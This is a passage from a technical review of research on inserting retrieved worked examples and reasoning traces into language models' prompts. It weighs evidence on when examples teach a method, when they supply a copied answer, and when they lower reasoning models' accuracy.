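In *ThinkRetrieve* (2026, accepted to EMNLP Findings), Singh, Ghosal and colleagues also let the solver make an attempt before they search. Like Wu and colleagues, who take the search query from the solver's own thinking, they insert what they find into the ongoing reasoning.

When the solver is about to stop thinking, the program asks it for a provisional answer. The program embeds the question and answer together and finds the stored problem whose question and solution are closest. It then reopens the solver's thinking, adds a sentence about checking again, and inserts the stored problem with its solution. This repeats until the solver has used up its token allowance. In one probability problem, the solver first reached 1/6, then corrected its answer to 1/3 after the inserted example brought out a distinction in counting that it had missed.

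The stored solutions come from a public collection of synthetic maths problems, so the tested models did not write any of them. Singh and colleagues removed every item with a similarity above 0.90 to any test question, which left 309,609 items. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models, using each model's best result across several token limits.

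| What the solver reads | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with normal thinking | 91.7 | 90.7 | 37.5 |
| Nothing, with prompts to keep thinking | 91.0 | 91.4 | 42.0 |
| Three similar examples before it starts | 91.2 | 90.3 | 37.8 |
| Random examples during its thinking | 91.4 | 91.0 | 42.9 |
| Similar examples during its thinking | 93.3 | 92.6 | 47.6 |

Similar examples at the start of the prompt did not help these models, which agrees with *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. When examples were given during thinking, similar ones beat random ones by 1.9, 1.5 and 4.6 points on the three benchmarks. The 4.6-point lead, on AIME, amounts to between one and two problems out of 30, but similar examples beat random ones for all five models on all three benchmarks.

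The provisional answer contributes little to this. When Singh and colleagues matched the question alone against stored questions alone, Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 91.0% to 90.2%, or four problems. That version also ignored the stored solutions, so the provisional answer may account for only part of the drop. Changing the embedding model shifted the score by less than half a point. The timing of retrieval seems to matter more than the query, perhaps because a solver that has already tried the problem can compare its own steps with the example's.

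Another result suggests that part of the lead comes from neither. Singh and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 problems with ThinkRetrieve and with simple prompts to keep thinking. At the smallest limit of about 2,000 tokens, the model solved 15.5% of the problems only with ThinkRetrieve and 3.5% only with the simple prompts. ThinkRetrieve inserted an average of 0.1 examples per problem at that limit, so at most about one problem in ten can have had an example. That is too few to account for all the improvements, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have helped.

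*What changes when retrieval waits for reasoning?*, a demonstration page for the method, calls for further controls to separate the effect of query quality from that of extra model calls. It proposes keeping the model, store and questions fixed while varying first the query and then where the examples go.

Inserted examples can also cause mistakes. Singh and colleagues found that if a stored problem is almost the same as the new one but differs in a way that matters, the solver can settle on the wrong answer in every sample, so a majority vote would also give the wrong answer.

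### Choosing by measured effect

These methods all rely on guesses about which examples will help. With an answer key, a program can test examples and keep those that raise accuracy. BRIDGE, the method in *From Few to Many* (2025), does this for long prompts made up of the model's own reasoning. It starts with reasoning chains that reached the right answer, as in Agarwal and colleagues' reinforced in-context learning. In the "optimize" step, a program searches for a subset of chains that scores well on held-out questions. In the "generate" step, the model uses that subset as examples to write new chains for the training questions. The two steps then repeat.

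Repeating the process could help only because the model solves more training questions each time and so has more examples. To check, the researchers restricted both BRIDGE and a version without the selection step to questions that the model had solved at the start. Without selection, repetition did not meaningfully improve on the first set of chains. BRIDGE's accuracy still rose, though by less than in the unrestricted version, so the selection step helps even without newly solved questions.

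BRIDGE uses the same examples for every question, so it can't give a geometry question different examples from an algebra question. In *Demonstration Notebook*, Tang and Dong (2024) recorded which examples led a model to the right answer on which training questions, and trained a small selector on these records. They left out questions that the model solved with every example they tried, since those don't show which example is better. The questions that an example helped with often lay close together in the embedding space but far from the example itself. If this pattern is general, choosing the example nearest to a new question will often miss the most useful one.

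In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the best of four trained selection methods beat randomly chosen examples by 1.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.9 with Llama-3.1-8B. The worst did slightly better than random with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 points worse with Llama-3.1-8B. All four scored lower on average than GraphIC, which needs no training.

### Variety and order

A search for the closest items tends to return several of the same kind. Memory-of-Thought avoids this by taking one item from each cluster, but Li and Qiu's comparison of search methods doesn't isolate the effect of the clusters. Fu and colleagues come closer by testing two trained methods, EPR, which ranks examples individually, and CEIL, which chooses a set that balances similarity against variety. CEIL scored 0.2 points higher than EPR with GPT-4o-mini and matched it with Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing examples for variety alone did worse.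 With Llama, Auto-CoT's examples, one from near the centre of each cluster, scored 3.4 points below random ones.

Most of these tests used checked solutions from datasets, so they would not show how well varied examples protect against mistakes shared across a model's own stored traces, like GPT-3's with the potatoes.

The order of the examples can also change the score. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that for maths questions, unlike classification, the differences between random orders grow as the prompt gets longer. The evidence for this growth is mixed, since in a repeat of the test with new examples, the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B on number theory was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128.

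Their explanation is that a model learns better from a gradual progression, as a student does from a textbook. To measure this, they embed each example with its question, reasoning and answer, and treat the sequence as a path through the embedding space. At each example, the path turns by an angle

$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\|e_i-e_{i-1}\|\,\|e_{i+1}-e_i\|}$$

where e_i is the embedding of the i-th example. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) doesn't turn, so the angle is 0°. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°. Over random orders of 128 examples, orders with less turning tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy.

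The researchers' method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for an order with little turning. There are too many orders to try them all, so a program treats the examples like towns on a delivery route and searches for a route with a low total score. Each step's score is the distance between the two examples plus a penalty for sharp turns. The penalty is approximate because it doesn't depend on which example comes next. Ordering 128 examples takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

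The researchers also built a deliberately bad order from the same examples. This order keeps neighbours close but reverses the penalty. The table averages accuracy over prompts of 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples. The smooth orders use two embedding models, and the bad order uses the second.

| Questions | Solver | Original order (%) | Smooth order, first embedding model (%) | Smooth order, second embedding model (%) | Sharp turns (%) |
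|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 88.0 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 84.6 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| Detective novels | GPT-5.2 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 85.4 | not run |
| | Qwen3-14B | 73.4 | 75.2 | 76.1 | not run |

Smooth orders gained one to four points on geometry and the detective novels. The largest single gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples. On number theory, smooth orders did no better than the original order in three of four comparisons, although sharp turns lowered scores by about three points. Avoiding a bad order therefore seems worthwhile, but searching for the best one helps only on some subjects.

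With 16 examples, Qwen3-14B did slightly worse with the first smooth order than with the original order on both kinds of maths question. Ordering probably matters less when a store retrieves only a few traces at a time, because three traces have only one turn to smooth and the program would have to reorder them for every new question.

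## Does a retrieved trace teach a method or supply an answer?

A retrieved example can raise a solver's accuracy without teaching it a method. Suppose the store holds a question about 12 pens at three for £2 with 10% off, and a new customer asks what a dozen pens cost at that price with a tenth taken off. The solver can copy the old answer, £7.20. If the customer wants 15 pens, the old answer is wrong, but the solver can keep every step and change the numbers: five groups cost £10, and 10% off leaves £9. A question about pencils at a different price and discount needs the same steps, but the solver has to recognise that the method applies. A benchmark score counts a correct answer the same way in all three cases.

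An experiment can test whether a retrieved trace teaches a method or supplies an answer by varying how similar the stored problem is to the new one. Some stored problems should share the method but not the numbers, so that a copied answer is wrong. If accuracy rises only when the two answers match, the model is copying. Testing with a random example also shows how much any worked example would have helped.

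### The similarity sweep

*GitOfThoughts* ran such an experiment on 200 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, using Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B as solvers. Each prompt contained one worked example, which was the test problem itself, a paraphrase of it, another problem on the same subject, or an unrelated problem. In a further run on 196 problems, the example used the same method as the test problem but different numbers, and its answer differed from the test problem's in at least 187 cases.

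| Worked example in the prompt | Average similarity | Change for the 7B model, in points (95% interval) | Change for the 32B model, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 (+6.0 to +18.0) | +28.5 (+22.0 to +35.0) |
| A paraphrase | 0.95 | +13.5 (+7.0 to +20.0) | +22.5 (+16.5 to +29.0) |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.5) | −3.6 (−8.7 to +1.5) |
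| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 (−7.5 to +2.5) | +0.5 (−5.0 to +6.0) |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 (−7.0 to +2.0) | +1.0 (−4.0 to +6.0) |

Without an example, the 7B model solved 53.0% of the 200 problems and the 32B model 57.5%. In the same-method run, the scores without an example were 54.6% and 60.7%.

With same-method examples, the two solvers solved eight and seven fewer of the 196 problems. Chance could explain these losses, but both intervals stop at +1.5 points, so a large hidden benefit is unlikely. Before running the larger model, the researchers decided to accept that a method had carried over only if the whole interval lay above zero, and to trust the test only if near-duplicates still helped and the solver had room to improve. The test met both conditions, but the interval included zero.

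The researchers conclude that memory has no effect below a similarity of about 0.8 and helps above it because the solver finds the answer in the retrieved trace. The larger solver gained about twice as much as the smaller one from near-duplicates, but no more from shared methods.

Copying can't be the full explanation, even for near-duplicates. The 7B model still got 35% of the problems wrong when its prompt contained the solution to the same problem, and the 32B model got 14% wrong.

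The exact boundary is also uncertain because the test groups jump from an average similarity of 0.72 to 0.95. More importantly, wording and answer change together between those groups. The paraphrases have nearly the same wording as the test problem and the same answer, while the same-method examples have looser wording and usually a different answer. The sweep contains no near-identical question with a different answer, like the one about 15 pens.

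### Nearly the same question, a different answer

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested that missing case in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, changing as few words as possible. The original method still solves the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a different, harder method. Every variant has a different answer from its original.

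The researchers gave the variants to 18 models from 2024, first with no example and then with the original problem and its solution. For 15 of the models, they also tried a random problem from the same subject. The table shows accuracy for five models.

| Solver | Simple variant: no example (%) | Random example (%) | Original problem (%) | Hard variant: no example (%) | Random example (%) | Original problem (%) |
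|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 62.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.4 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 |

On the simple variants, seeing the original problem as an example helped 17 of the 18 models, and the average gain across all 18 was 10.4 points. The exception was o1-mini, which already solved 95% of the variants. The models can't have gained by copying the original's answer, because it is always wrong for the variant. Random examples raised GPT-4o's score by only one point, so its gain didn't come from simply having a solution to read.

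Put together, the two experiments cover three of four cases.

| | Stored answer is right for the new question | Stored answer is wrong for the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical wording | +12.0 to +28.5 points (*GitOfThoughts*) | +10.4 points on average (Huang and colleagues) |
| Same method, looser wording | not run | −4.1 and −3.6 points (*GitOfThoughts*) |

The two experiments used different solvers, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. But the result in the top right cell contradicts the claim that memory helps only by supplying the answer. Solvers can also follow a stored solution line by line with new numbers, at least when the new question is almost the same as the stored one.

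Following a solution line by line is risky when the method no longer applies. One original problem seats ten people at a round table and asks for the chance that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard variant gives the three a speaking order and asks for the chance that the second speaker sits directly between the first and third. This is true of a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no example in its prompt, sometimes ignored the order and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues argue that models apply techniques learned in training without checking that they fit, and that an example can make this worse.

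Their counts show both effects on the hard variants. With the original in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 41 problems it had missed without it and missed 31 it had solved. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt. The average gain over the 18 models was only 2.0 points.

Similarity search doesn't separate the helpful originals from the misleading ones. Huang and colleagues searched the 279 originals with each variant as the query, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.995 for simple variants and 0.986 for hard ones. This measure averages a score over all queries, giving 1 if the right original comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on.

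### A variant test for the solver's own words

The examples in both experiments were solutions from a dataset. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, ran a similar test with text the solver had written itself, although their aim was to train AI tutors. A tutor model helps a student model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a problem. The student then attempts a variant with new numbers or a new story but the same solution structure. The researchers replace the tutor's messages with a placeholder, so the student can reuse only its own messages.

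They measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

$$g=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here p is the share of the student's 16 attempts that are right. A student that goes from 40% to 55% has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so g is 0.25. (If the student gets worse, the researchers use the plain difference.)

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the tutor, the average gain was 0.41 on the problem discussed and 0.21 on the variant. With the researchers' best tutor, the gains were 0.46 and 0.29. So about half or more of the gain carried over to new numbers, even for a small model that could see only its own words.

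Tutors that gave away the solution in most conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14 on the variants, and Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. They report no comparison with a conversation about an unrelated problem, so some of the gain may come from having any worked mathematics in the prompt. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because a random example lowered the same model's score in *MATH-Perturb*. The student's text also isn't quite the model's own trace, because the tutor steered what it wrote.

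### What do contamination checks rule out?

Arabzadeh and colleagues found gains on new problems, up to 30 points on AIME for one solver, while *GitOfThoughts* found none. Near-duplicates of the test questions in the Arabzadeh store would explain the difference, but the team took several steps to keep them out.

The first safeguard is the test problems' release dates. The AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 appeared after the collections that supplied the stored problems, so those exact problems can't be in the store. Release dates don't rule out overlap for MATH, a 2021 benchmark used to test smaller solvers, or for GPQA-Diamond, which dates from 2023.

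The second is the filter for shared runs of 13 tokens, which detects only copied wording. The question about a dozen pens "with a tenth taken off" requires the same calculation as the stored question, but the two may not share any run of 13 tokens. The filter would therefore let through most same-method problems and many paraphrases, which helped as much as exact copies in the similarity sweep.

An appendix also reports a check for overlap between the test questions and the raw traces that the retriever returned. No question overlapped with a retrieved trace by more than 5% on AIME, GPQA-Diamond or LiveCodeBench. Arabzadeh and colleagues consider raw traces a cautious choice for this check because they stay closer to the original wording than the rewrites do.

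But raw traces are also long, and the overlap measure divides by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. A 60-token question has 48 runs of 13 tokens. If a trace of 3,867 tokens, the length of the one on coin flips, contained the question word for word, the overlap would be 48 out of 3,855 runs, or 1.2%, and the check would miss it. The check would catch the same question in a 512-token chunk, where the overlap would be 9.6%.

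They also measured the embedding similarity between the test questions and the retrieved traces, but removed nothing on that basis because a retriever is supposed to return similar text. This is reasonable for problems that share a method, since a store built for customers' questions is useful when it holds problems that share a method with future ones. Paraphrases with the same answer are different, because a test that includes them measures look-up. Reporting accuracy separately for each band of similarity, as *GitOfThoughts* does, would show how much of a gain came from each kind of match.

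Some gains remain after filtering out stored items close in meaning to the test questions. ThinkRetrieve, for example, had gains with a store that excluded anything with a similarity above 0.90 to a test question.

The release dates make copied answers an unlikely explanation for Arabzadeh and colleagues' AIME results. Copying is harder to rule out for their MATH results. Retrieved step lists raised Qwen2.5-32B's MATH score by 6.8 points, and in *GitOfThoughts* a model of the same family and size gained 22.5 to 28.5 points from near-duplicates. Near-duplicates alone could therefore produce the 6.8-point gain if between a quarter and a third of the MATH questions had one in the store. The share would have to be larger if near-duplicates helped less on Arabzadeh and colleagues' questions, which were easier for the solver. They don't report how many near-duplicates there were, and the appendix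 check doesn't cover MATH.

Step lists outperform raw chunks on MATH, which could be because they present the method more clearly or because the model copies the final answer, which a step list includes and a chunk may lack. Repeating the test with the final answers deleted from the step lists would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Why do studies disagree about new problems?

Store size is one possible explanation. *GitOfThoughts* searched only 2,000 problems in its main MATH test and found few close matches, whereas Arabzadeh and colleagues' much larger store should contain more. Zhao and colleagues' cards worked better with a larger library, which fits this explanation. But size can't explain the same-method result, because the researchers gave the solver a suitable problem directly instead of searching for one.

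The length and detail of the stored text may also matter. *GitOfThoughts* names full reasoning traces and leading models, neither of which it tested, as the changes most likely to let a method carry over. Other results make detail the less likely explanation. The original solutions in *MATH-Perturb* were short and ordinary, and they still helped on problems with new numbers. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' tests, small solvers gained little or nothing from raw traces and much more from short lists of steps.

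There is better evidence that the solver's strength matters. In *MATH-Perturb*, showing the model the original problem removed about 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on the simple variants and 40% of GPT-4o's, but only 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 11% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. It is therefore unsurprising that a 7B solver gains nothing from a looser match. Going from 7B to 32B didn't help in *GitOfThoughts*, but Qwen2.5-32B is still far from a leading model, so its result doesn't show how stronger models would perform.

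Small models can follow a method when it is written as a general procedure. ReasonFlux templates are written this way, and the right template helped six open models solve variants of the original problems. A single worked solution includes numbers specific to its problem, so the model has to work out which parts apply to a new problem.

#### A 15-point gain that disappeared

Results from small test sets can disagree even when there is no real difference. In an early experiment, *GitOfThoughts* gave an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B a memory and tested it on GPQA-Diamond. The agent solved 30 study problems and saved general lessons without answers, which it could read while solving new problems. The experiment compared a plain text file, embedding search, and git, a version-control system for recording changes to files.

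On 40 questions, the agent scored 57.5% without memory and 72.5% with git. The 15-point lead was only a hint, because its interval ran from −2.5 to +32.5 points, so a second run repeated the comparison on 98 questions.

| Memory | 40 questions: accuracy (%) | 98 questions: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| Plain text file | 50.0 | 62.2 |
| Embedding search | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Git | 72.5 | 58.2 |

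The lead shrank to one point, or a single question. The plain text file went from worst in the small test to best, and the embedding search went from second to last.

The first result was a net gain of six questions out of 40. Its interval implies that git changed about 14 outcomes, ten for the better and four for the worse. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, and picking the best of three kinds of memory makes a lucky result more likely. GPT-5's gain of three AIME problems from trace chunks may also be due to chance.

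### Agents that follow their records

An agent's next task often resembles its past work more than one competition problem resembles another, so copying can be useful. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved records, the more closely the agent's output did too. This held for all three agents tested, including a driving agent, and the researchers call it experience-following. A good record of a near-identical task will therefore help, but the agent will probably follow a bad one too.

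*EvoMemBench* (2026) found that retrieval helped where tasks repeat. With DeepSeek V3.2, retrieving similar past cases had the best average rank of any kind of memory on tool-use tasks, in which agents repeatedly make similar calls with similar settings. Memory carried over less reliably between ALFWorld's household tasks, where it often made no difference or hurt performance.

### Reasoning written for another situation

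*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether old reasoning can replace new reasoning. An agent tidies a small file system with three log files, each locked or unlocked, and must archive only the unlocked ones. Occasionally a background job flips a file's lock and reports which file changed but not its new state. If a file starts locked and the job flips it twice, it is locked again. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state.

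The researchers saved 400 decision points for each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and inserted different text in place of the model's reasoning. The table shows how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

| Text in place of the reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
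| Reasoning the model wrote for a different history | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every file's state | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning about this history | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Reasoning written for another history had the right subject and style but didn't make the attempts any safer. The 82% looks worse than it is, because the agent made fewer attempts and hit a locked file about as many times as before. Many errors remained even with the correct table, so knowing the state wasn't enough. The agent also had to work out what the state allowed it to do.

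A second test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked. When Qwen3-8B worked on the locked version but was given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It never moved the file when given its reasoning about the locked version. In those 43 pairs, the model followed the supplied text over the facts in its prompt, much as a solver might carry the £8 from the pens question into the pencils question.

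The transplanted reasoning replaced the agent's own thinking, whereas a retrieved trace normally comes before the question and the solver can still reason for itself. The test shows that old reasoning is a poor substitute for new reasoning, but not whether old reasoning helps when the solver also does its own. The setting is also small, and both models come from Alibaba.

Another part of the experiment, closer to ordinary memory, varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Over episodes of eight turns, fresh reasoning cut the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that hit a locked file from 22.8% to about 2%. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which chance could explain. But in episodes of sixteen turns, keeping it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

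Earlier reasoning helped more when the agent did no fresh reasoning. On saved decisions, it cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100. But saved notes can become outdated. When the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and the job then locked it, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them.

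## Do models trained to reason at length still gain from examples?

Reasoning models write out their steps without being shown how, so an example can help only by supplying a method or showing what an answer should look like. It can also hurt, because the model may copy the example's style, length or numbers. *From Harm to Help* reports that DeepSeek tests its reasoning models without examples to avoid lowering their scores, and that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its own reasoning models. Most tests of capable models support this caution, although short hints and very long lists of examples have sometimes helped.

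*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measured how much reasoning reduces the benefit of examples on a simple task, rating how hard texts are to read. One example per difficulty level improved the models' ranking of the texts by 0.080 in rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect order) when they answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. For exact ratings, examples helped direct answers only about 1.3 times as much as answers with reasoning.

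### Examples that mainly teach the answer format

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that scoring errors had made examples look more useful than they were. They tested models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which follow instructions but don't have a long thinking mode. Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer, but the prompt told models to put the answer in a box, so the programs marked some correct responses wrong. Examples taught the models to end their responses in the expected way, which raised their scores without improving their reasoning.

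With a corrected program, eight retrieved examples did about as well as none, or worse, for most models on GSM8K and MATH. Examples still helped weak or old models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and LLaMA2-7B. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or the larger Qwen2.5-Max generally made better examples than the datasets' own solutions, but they seldom beat a prompt with no examples.

Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore examples. Their error counts suggest otherwise. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. With the examples, the model therefore got 92 of its earlier errors right and made 91 new ones. Any change to the prompt would have altered some answers, but the examples clearly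 affected the model's output.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how large the formatting effect can be. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one GSM8K example and scored the same solutions in two ways. A program that looked for the dataset's answer format marked 3.0% correct, while asking the model to state its final number gave 86.9%. With 16 examples, the first score rose to 81.1% and the second fell slightly to 84.5%.

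The table below uses the highest score across prompts with 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples, which slightly favours prompting with examples. Pushkin and colleagues produced each model's own examples by having it solve the training questions after the phrase "Let's think step by step" and keeping the solutions with correct answers.

| Solver | Question only (%) | Question and "Let's think step by step" (%) | Dataset's examples (%) | Own examples (%) |
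|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics, lost almost ten points when given the dataset's solutions. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an example can guide a model but also distract it, because the model has to adapt to someone else's style and format. If the model doesn't need the guidance, the example only distracts it.

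A model's own examples largely avoid that problem, but they add little. Compared with the step-by-step phrase alone, they lowered Mathstral's score by 0.6 points and raised Qwen's by 0.7 and Llama's by 3.0. The tests drew examples at random from a store of the model's own checked traces, so better retrieval might add more. The three models date from 2024 and GSM8K is easy, so the results are weak evidence about hard questions.

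### Full reasoning traces lower accuracy

*From Harm to Help* tested reasoning models on harder questions with much better examples. For each question, the researchers searched 114,000 stored problems for the most similar ones and put DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for one to three of them in the prompt. The models were three sizes of Qwen3 and two that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

Every solver, including one with 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on both benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by about 6 to 16 points with one trace and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one trace and by 4 to 8 with three.

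Lack of space may explain part of the steepest losses. The retrieved traces for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens and their written answers another 751, so three examples took up about 20,700 tokens. The researchers capped the context at 32,000 tokens. If that cap covered both the prompt and the response, a solver with three examples had about 11,000 tokens left for its own reasoning. One example would have left about 25,000, so something else must explain the losses from a single trace.

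The researchers propose two causes. The first is that a solver treats a similar-looking example as the same question and copies its steps. In their chemistry case, the example and the new question both asked for compounds "in order". The example ranked compounds by how much their shape slows a particular reaction, and the solver used a similar rule on a question about benzene compounds, where it didn't apply.

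Their mathematical illustration is less convincing. A question asks for eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After reading an example that splits the same digits into two groups, the solver concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although the researchers treat it as a copying error. The two sums add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires them to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because 36 is, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four digits that add up to 29, but four of these digits can add up to at most 26. The solver may have skipped this argument when it copied the number.

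The second cause is that the solver doesn't extract the useful method, or applies it wrongly. One AIME question asks how many ways eight people can choose chairs from a row of 16 so that nobody sits next to two others. The example listed every pair of neighbours to rule out forbidden pairs. The solver should have listed triples, but it assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. That misreading reduces the number of valid choices from 2,907 to 9.

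Examples can also lower a model's accuracy. On the altered everyday puzzles of *Absurd World* (2026), a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered everything correctly without examples, but only between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the type of puzzle.

### Taking the examples away before the answer

A reasoning model first writes its reasoning z and then its answer y to a question x. If the prompt contains a set of examples D, they can affect both stages:

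$$p(y,z\mid x,D)=p(z\mid x,D)\,p(y\mid x,z,D)$$

The researchers' quick fix removes D from the second factor. The solver reasons with the examples in its prompt, then a program deletes them and the solver answers from the question and its reasoning alone. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one example but worse than a prompt with no examples. Since some of the loss remained, much of the harm must happen while the solver is reasoning.

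Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, therefore also separates the example's reasoning from the solver's own. The questions about pens and pencils can illustrate its three steps.

1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one. It might note that both sell items in groups and then apply a discount, but with different prices.
2. It reads the stored reasoning and, guided by the comparison, extracts only the techniques that should carry over, such as counting the groups before pricing them.
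3. It solves the new question using those notes, without the old working. The £8 that belongs to the pens is no longer there to copy.

A longer version then revises the solution for up to three rounds. In each round, the model suggests possible errors in calculation, logic, assumptions or interpretation, reviews the suggestions, and uses the best one to edit its reasoning.

The table compares both versions with majority votes that use no examples. For the short version, the researchers chose a vote over three answers because each method gives the model the question three times. For the long version, they chose a vote over 32 answers as a rough match.

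| Benchmark | Solver | No examples (%) | Vote over 3 (%) | Short version (%) | Vote over 32 (%) | Long version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
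| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Both versions turn a loss into a gain, but other uses of the extra computing work about as well. The short version beat the vote over three answers by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME and by at most 0.2 on GPQA-Diamond. In four of six comparisons, it scored lower than a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The long version beat that method every time, but it scored lower than the vote over 32 answers in four of six cases. The long version's scores are also the best of its three rounds of revision for each solver and benchmark, so they slightly overstate its performance.

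GPT-4.1, which has no built-in thinking stage, gained the most, 14 points on AIME 2025. For a model like this, three separate steps are also three chances to reason. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA-Diamond.

### A gain that depended on the prompt

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with models from the same DeepSeek family. Five fixed examples with short solutions raised accuracy in most of their tests, sometimes severalfold.

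| Solver | AIME 2024: no examples (%) | Five examples (%) | MATH: no examples (%) | Five examples (%) | GSM8K: no examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 20.0 | 29.4 | 67.2 | 35.7 | 81.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7 | 23.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 69.1 |

The problem with this result is the low scores without examples. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 42.0% of AIME 2025 without examples in *From Harm to Help*, but only 6.7% of AIME 2024 in Ge and colleagues' tests. Their prompt was just the problem between "Question:" and "Answer:", which is probably unlike the chat format these models learned. Many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, while on AIME the 32B model averaged 414 phrases such as "Wait, let's check" per question. With five examples, that average fell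 to 2.6. The researchers think the examples cured overthinking, but hundreds of repetitions look more like a model stuck in a loop. Their program always picked the most likely next token, which makes loops harder to escape.

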